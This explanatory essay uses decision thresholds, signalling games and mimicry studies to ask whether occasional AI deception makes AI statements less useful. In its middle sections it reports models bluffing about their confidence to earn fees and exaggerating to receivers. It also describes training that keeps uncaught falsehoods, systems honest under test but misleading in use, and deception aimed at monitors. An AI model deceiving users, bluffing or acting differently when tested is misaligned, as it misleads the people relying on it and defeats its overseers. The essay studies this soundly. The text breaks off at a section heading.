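# Does occasional deception by AI systems make all AI statements less useful?

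## What relying on an AI's word means, and when it stops paying

People now ask AI systems questions they used to take to a doctor, a reference book or a colleague, and they often act on the answer because the system gave it. Some of the answers are false, and some of the false ones recur because they serve a purpose other than informing the user, such as winning approval. Unless users can spot these answers and skip them, any caution they apply to them will also apply to the true ones.

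Animals with warning colours face a version of this problem. Predators learn to avoid venomous or foul-tasting species that have these colours, and harmless species that copy them share the protection. He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022) note in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* that where the copies are common, predators attack the species they copy more often too. Fallis (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that realistic fakes similarly reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. We need both arithmetic and evidence to tell whether deceptive statements by AI systems do the same to truthful ones, how large the loss is and what limits it. The arithmetic needs some definitions first.

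### Testimony, error and deception

*AI testimony* is any statement by an AI system that a person accepts, or might accept, because the system made it. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can give testimony. Freiman's (2024) *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* identifies three reasons why standard theories reserve the word for people: machines don't intend to inform anyone, nobody can hold them responsible for what they state, and they can disappoint a user but cannot betray one. Freiman proposes a separate concept for machines. An AI must generate the statement and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. The listener must experience it much as they would a person's statement, and it must be true. The truth condition suits a theory of knowledge, but a study of deception needs a term that also covers false statements.

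*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that present-day language models cannot make assertions, though people may still get knowledge from them in some other way. This dispute matters little to a listener with a decision to make. In one of Freiman's examples, a driver's navigation system announces that a road is closed. If the driver turns off and the road was open, the detour is just as long whether or not the system "asserted" anything. According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), people in practice treat factual AI output as testimony, verifying it when they can and otherwise adjusting their trust.

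*Deceptive output* is an AI statement that induces a false belief as part of a systematic pattern that serves some goal, whether or not the system intends it. An honest mistake is an *error*. This definition draws on Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), whose survey *AI Deception* borrows its approach from research on animal signals. A *receiver* is whoever gets a signal or statement and decides whether to act on it. Chen and colleagues call a signal deceptive when the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given what the receiver has come to believe, and that belief differs from what the sender believes.

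The last of these conditions is hard to reconcile with the survey's aim of leaving out mental states, because it requires some account of what an AI system believes. Park and colleagues (2023), in an earlier survey also called *AI Deception*, require only a regular pattern of false beliefs in users and evidence that the pattern arises because the system is optimising for something other than the truth. A chatbot that agrees with its users regardless of the facts would qualify if training had rewarded it for pleasing them.

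An invented citation can be an error or a deception. A language model with no access to the right reference may make up a plausible one, which Chen and colleagues class as an error. It remains an error even if it happens to impress the user and gets the model good feedback. It becomes deception when the model consistently invents citations because they are rewarded. Chen and colleagues offer three observable tests for deception: the false signal becomes more likely as its value to the sender rises, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do.

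The distinction between error and deception doesn't matter to a receiver who only counts false statements. A wrong drug dose does the same damage whether the source was mistaken or lying. The *honest share* of a source, written p, is the fraction of its statements that are true, so despite the name, an error lowers it as much as a deception does.

The difference between error and deception starts to matter once a system adapts to its user. Suppose a user checks half of a system's statements and finds 2% of them false. If these are errors, and spread evenly, then about 2% of the unchecked half are false too. But if training has favoured whatever users let through, false statements may be concentrated in the unchecked half, at a rate of 25%, say, and the user would still find only 2% in the half they check. Errors can also cluster, for instance in obscure subjects, but they don't move when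 the user starts checking somewhere else. This adaptation requires no intention to mislead, only a process that preserves the false statements users don't catch. Chen and colleagues warn that tools for monitoring AI systems may similarly encourage deception aimed at the monitors.

### Trust and reliance

*Reliance* is acting on a statement, and researchers measure it by observing what people do. *Stated trust* is what people say about their trust when asked. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice.

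Trust and reliance can move in different directions. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI systems' hallucinations and shallow reasoning but still relied on them heavily. They described AI as "terrible at math" but also as the "only option" for a student stuck at 2 AM. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, describes the same gap: people may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust one highly without ever having assessed its advice. A survey showing that trust in AI has fallen is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped using what AI systems tell them.

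Raees and Papangelis also distinguish reliance from *appropriate* reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will mostly do well, but hasn't shown that they can tell when it is wrong.

### The break-even share

Let acting on a true statement gain the receiver g, let acting on a false one lose l, and let ignoring a statement yield 0. If the receiver cannot tell true from false, acting on a statement is worth, on average,

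p × g − (1 − p) × l

and this is above zero only if

p > l / (g + l).

The right-hand side is the *break-even share*, the honest share below which an unchecked statement is not worth acting on. Medicine has long used the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic version, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with g and H with l gives the break-even share.

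If a programmer asks an AI system why a program keeps failing, a true diagnosis might save 10 minutes and a false one might waste 40. The break-even share of true diagnoses is then 40/50, or 80%. A system that was always right would save 10 minutes per diagnosis. The average saving falls to 7.5 minutes if 5% of diagnoses are false, 5 minutes if 10% are false, and zero if 20% are false, because one false diagnosis cancels the time saved by four true ones.

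Past that point, the programmer does better to ignore everything the system says, including the true statements. If 21 of every hundred statements are false, ignoring all hundred gives up 79 true ones that would have saved 790 minutes, but it avoids 21 false ones that would have wasted 840. The loss of those true statements is what the comparison with mimicry points to, and it happens even to a careful user who has made no mistake.

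How much falsehood a receiver can tolerate depends on the ratio of l, the loss from relying on a false signal, to g, the gain from relying on a true one. This ratio varies widely between uses. For warnings, g is often larger than l. Suppose a predator avoids harm worth 40 by heeding a true warning and misses a meal worth 10 by heeding a false one. It breaks even when 10/50, or 20%, of the warnings are true, so it should keep heeding them even when most of the animals that carry the signal are harmless.

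Assigning a value of zero to ignoring a statement also assumes that the receiver has nothing better to turn to and loses nothing by going without. If the alternative is worth v, the condition becomes p > (l + v)/(g + l). A programmer with an expert colleague nearby, whose help is worth 5 minutes net of the interruption, should rely on the AI system only if more than 90% of its statements are honest. For a programmer who will lose 5 minutes by having no answer, the threshold is 70%. The student at 2 AM is in the second position, which may be part of why low trust and heavy reliance occur together.

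Real statements also come with clues, such as an odd detail or a source that does not fit. Lynn (2005), in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, models a predator that has similar clues. Prey vary in appearance, the good and bad types overlap, and the predator picks the cut-off that gives the best average result. When the bad type is rare, the best cut-off is permissive. As the bad type becomes common, the cut-off tightens, making the predator less likely to attack any given bad animal but also more likely to pass up a good one. The total number of attacks on bad prey still rises at first, because the predator meets more of them, and falls only after the bad type has passed intermediate abundance. A user in the same situation would begin to discard true statements that look slightly doubtful well before the break-even share, so some of the loss would be gradual.

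Rules of this sort maximise the benefit from each encounter separately, so they can go wrong when a receiver meets one signaller after another. Holen and Sherratt (2020) reviewed models of this situation and found that more bad signallers can make a receiver either more or less willing to accept. The receiver can become more willing when the only harm in a bad outcome is missing a better one. If a poor answer merely takes up time that a good answer would have used better, holding out for a good answer becomes less worthwhile as good answers become rarer. The simple rule is safest where a false statement does real damage. It calculates when accepting is worthwhile, but people may not follow it. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the thresholds doctors use in practice have typically differed greatly from the calculated ones.

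### What a check is worth

The programmer could also test each diagnosis before acting on it. The test takes 3 minutes and always gives the right verdict. Testing every diagnosis and acting only on those that pass is worth p × 10 − 3 minutes per diagnosis.

| Statements that are false | Minutes saved per statement, acting unchecked | Minutes saved per statement, checking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7 |
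| 5% | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 7.5% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 10% | 5 | 6 |
| 20% | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | −15 | 2 |
| 70% | −25 | 0 |

When fewer than 7.5% of the statements are false, the test takes more time than it saves. Above that, it is better than accepting every statement unchecked, and it remains worth doing until 70% are false. Each additional percentage point of false statements loses the programmer an average of 30 seconds per statement without the test and 6 seconds with it. If a fifth of the statements are false, the system is worthless without the test, but with it the system is half as valuable as a perfect one.

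Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two similar thresholds for doctors choosing whether to withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, finds the same three bands for readers of scientific papers, who ignore authors with a poor reputation, check the work of those in the middle and trust those at the top. The birds studied by He et al. behaved somewhat similarly, tasting and then rejecting prey most often when roughly half the warning-coloured prey were mimics.

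Kuhle also shows that the middle band narrows from both ends as checking takes longer, and eventually disappears. If a test takes 6 minutes, the programmer should check only systems with an honest share between 60% and 85%. Once it takes gl/(g + l), which is 8 minutes with these payoffs, checking is never worthwhile, and the programmer must again choose between believing the system and ignoring it. Kuhle worries that AI itself increases the burden of checking, because it makes papers easier to write while the attention available for verifying them stays fixed. The effect reverses if AI reduces the work of verifying papers faster than the work of writing them.

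Real checks also miss some falsehoods. Kuhle's formula for an imperfect check adds a term for these misses. If the programmer's test caught 90% of falsehoods, its value when 20% of statements are false would drop from 5 minutes to 4.2. That loss is modest if the misses are random, but an adaptive sender would have reason to produce more of the falsehoods that the test misses.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a rule of this kind on an AI reviewer checking AI-written financial briefs. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile whenever the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The reviewer, a single model, checked more when the experimenters gave it a higher error rate, but not in the pattern the paper's theory predicted, and it used partial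 checks too little. The result does not apply directly to people, who seldom know the error rate.

### When receivers cannot tell one system from another

So far the honest share has described one system, but often it describes a group. *Pooling* means judging several sources by their average because the receiver cannot, or does not, tell them apart. A company's help tool might pass questions to different models without showing which one answered, or a user might see the models' names and still think of every answer as "what AI says".

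Suppose the programmer has no way to check diagnoses and gets them from two systems, A, which is 99% honest, and B, which is 70% honest. If the systems supply equal numbers of statements, 84.5% are honest overall. That is above the break-even share, so the programmer acts on everything and saves an average of 2.25 minutes per statement. If the programmer could tell the systems apart, they would ignore B's statements and save 9.5 minutes on each of A's. The average saving across both systems would then be 4.75 minutes per statement, more than twice as much.

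If B supplies two thirds of the statements, the pooled share falls to 79.7%, and the programmer now does best to ignore every statement, including A's, even though A hasn't changed. Improving A wouldn't help, because even with A at 100% the pool would only reach 80%, the point at which acting gains nothing. B therefore harms A, which loses its audience, and A's users, who lose 9.5 minutes for each of A's statements they no longer act on. This is separate from the harm B does to people who believe it.

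Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which tries to work out the economic costs of dishonesty, is the standard account of this kind of harm in economics. Used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, and at that price the owners of good cars prefer not to sell. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated market in which good and bad AI systems sell at the same price, and varies how much users learn about quality before they choose. In that market, even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if it reliably flags the bad systems. Such a badge would also help the programmer, who only needs to know which statements come from B.

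Checking helps here as well. When two thirds of the pool comes from B, the 3-minute test would save the programmer about 5 minutes per statement instead of none. A's users would still lose some time because of B's conduct, since they would be testing statements of which 99 in 100 were true.

Pooling describes how a receiver judges a group at a given moment. *Spillover* occurs when one AI system's conduct changes how people judge another. Pooling can occur without much spillover, for example if users have always lumped AI systems together and learn nothing new from the latest failure.

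Whether true statements lose their value in practice therefore depends on whether receivers discover the falsehoods, whether they can tell sources apart, and how long checking takes. The programmer in the example knew how often the system was honest. A programmer who never traced the wasted time back to the system would keep acting on its statements and, if 30% were false, would lose an average of 5 minutes on each. The true statements would keep all their influence, and the harm would come from believing too much. A programmer who had heard alarming stories and thought 25% were false when only 5% were would ignore the system and give up an average of 7.5 minutes per statement. Being able to tell A from B protects A's users however bad B becomes. If a test takes 3 minutes, the programmer can still use a system that is wrong a fifth of the time, but if it takes 8 minutes, the programmer can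 only believe the system or ignore it.

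## Signalling models: when listeners still believe a source that sometimes lies

The programmer in the last section had to take as given how often a system was honest, but senders can change how often they lie. A sender that benefits from being believed has a reason to lie, but also a reason to stop before receivers give up listening. Economists and biologists have studied this balance for decades, and in many of their models receivers still believe a source that sometimes lies. The lies still leave receivers worse off, often because true messages become vaguer or less convincing.

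### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when it is free to send and the receiver cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and who wants the receiver to act a little differently than the receiver would choose to. In every *equilibrium*, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth lies in.

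Suppose a garage's AI assistant has measured the wear on a customer's brakes, from 0 (new) to 1 (worn out), with every value equally likely. The customer wants to spend an amount that matches the wear, but the garage wants the customer to spend as if the wear were higher by b. If customers took exact figures at face value, the assistant would add b to each one. If customers expected this and subtracted b, the assistant would gain by adding 2b. Customers could therefore never safely believe an exact figure.

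Reporting a range can be stable even when reporting an exact figure isn't. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for when both sides' losses grow with the square of the error: each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. If b is 0.12, there is room for two ranges, 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1. A customer who hears "low" spends 0.13, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "high" spends 0.63. When the wear is 0.26, the garage would like the customer to spend 0.12 more than that, or 0.38. This is 0.25 away from either amount, so the assistant gains nothing by switching reports. The garage prefers "low" when the wear is below 0.26 and "high" when it is above, so the assistant's reports are true.

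The further interests diverge, the fewer ranges are possible. There can be at most seven when b is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. Once b reaches 0.25, a single range covers everything and the message carries no information. At 0.12, two ranges still cut the customer's average squared error by 58% compared with hearing nothing. These numbers are upper limits, because customers might ignore every message. The assistant would then have no reason to make its messages informative, and the customers would be right to ignore them.

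In these equilibria, customers interpret "high" correctly, so the assistant doesn't fool them, but they get less precise information. The garage loses too, because vague reports make spending vary around the amount it wants. Both would do better if the garage could commit its assistant to reporting exact figures and customers knew it had done so.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether language models send ranges in this way. They gave eight models the sender's role, told them the true value, the bias b and the payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly announced the true value plus b rather than a range, so with a bias of 0.12, 0.40 became 0.52. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), the messages scored 0.96 at the smallest bias and 0.82 at the largest, excluding one model that often broke the required format. The most informative equilibria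 score 0.53 and 0.18 at those biases. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference.

This is only partly encouraging. A customer who believed 0.52 would overspend by exactly the amount the garage wanted, but the receiver in the experiment was a statistical procedure that had learned to subtract the bias. Exaggerating therefore gained the sender nothing, and being vague would have left it worse off. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show how these models would behave where vagueness benefits the sender. When told how many ranges to use, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, so at least some of them could probably communicate more strategically if something pushed them to.

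### Building credibility and spending it

The garage's customers know what its interests are. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) instead models a receiver who is repeatedly advised by the same adviser and is unsure of the adviser's motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants the receiver to get things right, or an enemy, who wants the receiver to get them wrong. After each round the receiver finds out whether the advice was true.

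A friend never lies, so one lie exposes an enemy for good and ends its influence. Each true statement makes the receiver more confident that the adviser is a friend, and more willing to act on the next statement. An enemy therefore has to weigh the damage a lie would do now against the damage it could do later if it kept its credibility. When little is at stake now and a lot will be at stake later, it often does better to tell the truth until the big decision arrives, and then lie. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how states manage secret intelligence sources, describe this order, building trust first and exploiting it later, as typical of such models.

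*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) describes a 20-round version in which one adviser in five always tells the truth and the rest are hostile. The fifth round counts five times as much as any other. The table uses the paper's equilibrium to follow an adviser that has not lied so far.

| Round | Stake | Chance the adviser is a friend | Chance a hostile adviser lies now | Chance this statement is a lie |
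|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 46% | 31% |
| 3 | 1 | 47% | 39% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 59% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 5 | 65% | 100% | 35% |

By the fifth round the adviser has told the truth every time, so the receiver has more reason than ever to think it is a friend. But a lie is now more than four times as likely as it was in the fourth round. A receiver with a break-even share of 80% should act on the fourth statement and ignore the fifth.

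An honest record is weak evidence about high-stakes advice because it distinguishes friends from enemies only if enemies would have lied by now. If every enemy waited until the fifth round to lie, friends and enemies would have identical records until then. The chance of facing a friend would still be 20%, and 80% of fifth-round statements would be lies. But a receiver who wrongly assumed that enemies lie half the time in every round would, after four true statements, put the chance of a friend at 80% and the chance of a lie in the fifth round at only 10%.

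Many people seem to reason like that second receiver. Ettinger and Jehiel had 417 people, mostly undergraduates in Paris, play the game, with computers as the truthful advisers. About 25% of the time, the human senders told the truth until the key round and then lied. The equilibrium share was between 7.5% and 18%, depending on the version. This tactic earned senders more than the others they tried, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious in the key round. Ettinger and Jehiel may have encouraged this mistake by telling receivers that human senders lied half the time overall. Still, these receivers lost money by believing too much, and the occasional lies did not make them discount true statements.

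### When a lie looks like bad luck

In Sobel's model, the receiver can be sure that a false statement came from an enemy, but real advisers also make honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, showed that an adviser with imperfect information can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because any one false statement might have been an honest mistake.

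*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. In its model, an agent reports high or low confidence in a task, and a user decides whether to pay the agent to attempt it or do it themselves. The agent earns its fee even if it fails. Some agents report honestly and others try to earn as many fees as possible. The user doesn't know which kind of agent they are dealing with or how capable it is.

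Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents cannot all report honestly in equilibrium. If they did, the user would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent would then bluff, because bluffing would earn a fee without harming its reputation. By the same reasoning, an agent can bluff more when the user trusts it more, because the user more readily excuses its failures.

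To test whether a language model would bluff, the researchers gave one the agent's role and told it the true chance of success on each task, so any false report had to come from the incentives rather than from misjudging its own ability. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete. Even where bluffing every time was the best policy, it bluffed only 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to hire it.

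The distortion also appeared on real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it. Even true confident reports were less useful inside the game, because a larger share of confident reports were false.

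Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what they could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, and responded in the best possible way, would recover only 29% of that loss. The other 71%, equal to nearly half of the possible gains, would still be lost because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones.

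These figures come from one model with a simulated user and depend on the game's payoffs, so they don't measure what real users of AI agents lose. But they show that deception can do more damage by making true statements less useful than by getting false ones believed. Extra suspicion can also leave users worse off. In one set of calculations where every agent was strategic but most were highly able, a trusting user did better than a sophisticated user with mistaken expectations, who turned down too much good help.

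Undetected lies also distort reputations in a simpler way. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of refurbished phones whose public score falls only when a buyer discovers a lie. Suppose the seller admits the faults in 50 of 100 bad phones and lies about the other 50, and buyers detect 10 of the lies. The score reflects 50 honest reports and 10 lies, so it settles around 83%, even though the seller is honest about only half of the bad phones.

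Unlike Sobel's enemy, this seller gains nothing from cycles of building a reputation and then exploiting it, at least when its score moves slowly. Its best policy is to hold its score at a single level, because every phone sale carries the same stake. When Arcaklioglu and Eksin made demand seasonal, so that some periods were worth more than others, the cycles became profitable. If buyers knew how many lies went undetected and corrected for it, the seller would have no reason to manage its score and would do best to either always lie or never lie.

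### What keeps the share of liars down

Biologists reached similar conclusions about animals that advertise their strength or need. According to the *handicap principle*, a signal stays honest if producing it harms undeserving animals more than the response would help them. Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the Handicap Principle*, pointed out that signals need only be honest on average. Some animals may be able to signal with less harm to themselves, and receivers can't tell which ones. These animals can gain by cheating, and receivers will keep responding as long as cheats are rare enough.

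Receivers stop responding when the share of honest signals falls below their break-even share, which limits how many animals can cheat. If receivers need 80% of signals to be honest, and 40 of every 100 animals are strong and signal truthfully, up to ten weak animals can signal falsely before receivers stop responding. The actual number may be well below ten, depending on how many weak animals happen to lose little by signalling.

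In Rowell, Ellner and Reeve's (2006) *Why Animals Lie*, dishonesty instead persists because several kinds of listener, with different things at stake, hear the same signal. An animal that calls to attract mates may also be heard by rivals, and a partly honest signal can draw a useful response from each. Signallers and listeners adjust their behaviour according to what has recently benefited them. If lying becomes too common, the listeners it harms respond less, so lying benefits signallers less and becomes less common again.

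How much lying such a system can support depends on which listeners the signaller needs. Suppose rivals back down if at least 20% of signals are honest, because fighting a strong opponent is so dangerous, while mates respond only if at least 80% are honest. A signaller that needs both audiences must keep at least 80% of its signals honest, but one that needs only rivals can drop to 20%, and mates then lose a signal they could have used. Similarly, a general-purpose chatbot that gets most of its income from people with little to lose from a false answer could keep those users while lying far too often for more demanding users, such as pharmacists, to rely on it.

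The phone seller faces the same kind of limit. Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that the seller's best policy becomes more truthful as buyers lose more by buying a bad phone, and less truthful as they lose more by passing up a good one.

### Bad sellers, bad groups and common standards

In the models above, receivers stop believing a sender that lies too much. When they can't tell senders apart, they stop believing honest senders too. Akerlof's used-car market shows how severe this effect can be. In his main example, scaled here to dollars, owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Every car could therefore be sold at a price that benefits both sides, but buyers can't see a car's quality before they pay.

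At a price of $20,000, every owner would sell. The average car would be worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer, so nobody would buy. At $15,000, the owners of the best cars would keep them. The average value would drop to $7,500 for owners and $11,250 for buyers, and again nobody would buy. Each price cut drives the best remaining cars off the market, until there is no trade.

When users distrust AI in general, companies usually keep offering their good systems and decide how much to spend on making the next one truthful. If users judge every system by the average, most of the benefit of one company's extra spending goes to its competitors. Companies will therefore spend too little on truthfulness, even if users would have paid for it.

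A group's bad reputation can also outlast the members who earned it. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, modelled a group whose members have individual records that outsiders see only imperfectly, so outsiders judge each member partly by the group's past behaviour. If the group has behaved badly, outsiders trust its members less. Members then gain less from keeping a clean record, so more of them misbehave and the group's reputation stays bad. Newcomers can suffer for misconduct that happened before they joined, and a short period of good behaviour may not be enough to restore outsiders' trust.

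*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues for common standards of truthfulness, and both models strengthen its case. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Institutions would evaluate systems before and after release, and developers would train them explicitly to be truthful. Nobody would have to prove that a system meant to deceive. An effective standard would raise the average by which users judge every system, so careless developers would harm careful ones less. It could also supply the commitment that the garage lacked.

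Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use the standard for censorship or propaganda. Pooling creates another danger. If users trust AI systems in general because most of them meet the standard, a system that doesn't meet it can exploit that trust. A common standard would therefore need a reliable label showing which systems comply.

A rule against falsehood may also lead senders to leave things out. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had language models play both sides of job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts and chose which to state. Half of the facts could be checked, but the receiver had a limited number of checks and each one lowered its payoff. The sender was penalised if a fully reliable check contradicted a claim. The receiver then estimated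 all the facts, including those the sender had left out.

To isolate the effect of checking, they reran one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped inventing facts but left out more of the unfavourable ones. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under these rules and least accurate when it could check nothing. It also rejected more true claims as checking became weaker, which would hurt honest senders. So the objection is correct about omission, but in this pairing the receiver was still better off when it saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned.

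The main tournament, with five models in each role, suggests that rejecting some true claims need not lower a receiver's payoff much. GPT-5-mini rejected true claims that made up 22% of the total importance of the facts, about twice as much as Gemini 3 Flash did, yet their average payoffs were nearly the same. GPT-4.1-mini rejected the fewest true claims but had by far the lowest payoff, having spent more than twice as much on checks as any other receiver.

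### Which assumptions fit deployed AI systems

Cheap talk is a fair description of most AI testimony. A language model can state a falsehood as easily as a truth, so the handicap principle offers little protection unless a law or warranty penalizes false statements or a demand for proof makes them harder to sustain. Conflicts of interest are plausible too, since a company may earn more from longer conversations or larger purchases. The customer at the garage knew the size and direction of the bias and could allow for it, but chatbot users seldom know either, and a system may be reliable about chemistry and flattering about its user's business plan.

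Sobel's enemy fits less well, because it pursues one aim throughout and plans across rounds, while many chatbots carry little from one conversation to the next. Training could still produce the same pattern without any plan, because it can preserve falsehoods that go uncaught. The system would then build a good record on questions users can check and mislead them on questions they can't, which may well be where they most need advice. Similarly, a system that could tell a test from real use might be honest in every test and still mislead users.

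Receivers in these models also learn things that users often don't. Sobel's receiver discovers the truth after every round, and many of the other receivers know how often senders lie. A person who asks a chatbot for medical or legal advice may never find out whether it was right, so the phone seller's inflated score is a closer match to that situation. But one AI system talks to millions of people. If they pooled the falsehoods they caught, they could build a fuller record than any human adviser's clients could, though it would still miss falsehoods nobody noticed.

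Such a record would soon go out of date, because developers often replace their models and may keep the product's name. The new model could be more or less honest than the old one, but users would at first judge it by what its predecessor did, as with Tirole's newcomers.

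## Harmless mimics of dangerous animals: what experiments and field studies show

In the last section's models, receivers stop responding to a signal when too many senders fake it. Biologists can test this directly with warning colours by setting how many of the signals are false and recording how predators respond.

A *warning signal* is a feature that deters predators by indicating that an animal is dangerous, foul-tasting or hard to catch. *Why aren't warning signals everywhere?* (Kikuchi, Herberstein and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 5% of amphibian species have an obvious one. In *Batesian mimicry*, which the naturalist Henry Walter Bates described in 1862, a harmless species copies the signal of a defended one. Here the honest share is the fraction of animals with the signal that are defended, and reliance means that predators avoid all animals with the signal.

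*Mimics without models* (Pfennig and Mullen, 2010) sets out the standard prediction that mimics lose protection as the defended species becomes rarer, both in absolute numbers and relative to the mimics, and have no protection where it is absent. Standard theory also predicts the extra attacks on the defended species mentioned in the first section, because predators that eat mimics without ill effect become more willing to attack anything with the same signal. But many field experiments measure only what happens to the mimics.

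### Starlings and mealworms

The classic laboratory test is Brower's *Experimental Studies of Mimicry. IV* (1960). Brower offered caged starlings a mixture of distasteful mealworms and palatable mimics, and varied the proportions. The starlings ate more of the mimics as the share of distasteful mealworms fell. But the mimics still had some protection when they made up 60% of the mixture, as Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018) note in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*. In a later experiment, toads and frogs likewise ate fewer honeybee mimics when there were more honeybees.

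When 60% were mimics, only 40% of the signals were true. A starling that still kept away was behaving as if its break-even share of true signals were below 40%, even though the worst result of a mistake was a bad taste. But the food available to a bird matters a great deal, and a cage limits it.

### Fake snakes inside and outside the coral snake's range

Coral snakes in the southern United States have rings of red, black and yellow or white, and their venom can kill an adult human. Several harmless kingsnakes have similar rings. In a 2001 *Nature* paper, Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig tested whether the rings protect kingsnakes where no coral snakes live. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes how they made about 1,200 snakes from plasticine and wire and put them out at 40 sites. Coral snakes lived at 14 of the 24 sites in Arizona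 and 8 of the 16 in the Carolinas.

The team tied the replicas down in threes. One had a kingsnake's rings, one had the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one was plain brown. The team included the striped replica to learn whether predators were avoiding the ringed pattern or just bright colours. Weeks later, they collected the replicas and looked for tooth marks, mostly from mammals such as foxes, coyotes and raccoons. The person who scored the damage did not know where each replica had been.

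Ringed replicas received about 13% of attacks in the parts of Arizona with coral snakes, about 50% in the parts without them, and 65% outside the coral snake's range in North Carolina, according to the University of North Carolina's Endeavors. If predators had attacked at random, the share would have been a third. On average, predators in the parts of Arizona with coral snakes attacked a ringed replica about 0.3 times as often as each of the others, while those outside the range in North Carolina attacked it nearly four times as often.

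Attacks on ringed replicas increased gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, as coral snakes became rarer. In one Arizona mountain range, predators behaved differently at sites no more than about three miles apart.

Outside the coral snake's range, then, the rings put a snake at greater risk, probably because they made it easy to see. In a 2007 follow-up that Pfennig and Mullen describe, predators there also attacked replicas with the kingsnake's pattern more often than those without it.

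These results are strong evidence that mimics depend on the defended species, but they do not show whether mimics harm it. The researchers compared places with and without coral snakes, but did not vary the number of kingsnakes or measure attacks on coral snakes. David Pfennig told *Endeavors* that predators might start attacking both kinds if they learned that most ringed snakes were harmless, but the experiment did not test this idea. If anything, the low share of attacks inside the coral snakes' range suggests that they were still well protected there, even though kingsnakes shared their signal.

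Learning may have had little to do with predators' avoidance of the coral snake pattern. Karin Pfennig, another of the researchers, pointed out that a predator may not survive its first bite from a coral snake. Some birds avoid the pattern without having learned to. In experiments that Pfennig and Mullen review, two tropical birds, the turquoise-browed motmot and the great kiskadee, avoided wooden rods painted with red, yellow and black rings. Where avoidance is inborn, a surplus of mimics can weaken it only over generations, as bolder predators eat better and leave more young.

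Mimics can also outlast the conditions that made them effective. The scarlet kingsnake's range extends 650 km beyond that of the eastern coral snake, which it mimics, and 60% of the area the kingsnake occupies has no coral snakes. In 10 of the 12 North American cases that Pfennig and Mullen surveyed, the mimic's range extended beyond that of the species it copies. Their explanations include mimics interbreeding with others from inside the range, and defended species dying out in places where their mimics survive. The prevalence of a false signal therefore doesn't show that it still deceives anyone.

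### Paper butterflies in Singapore

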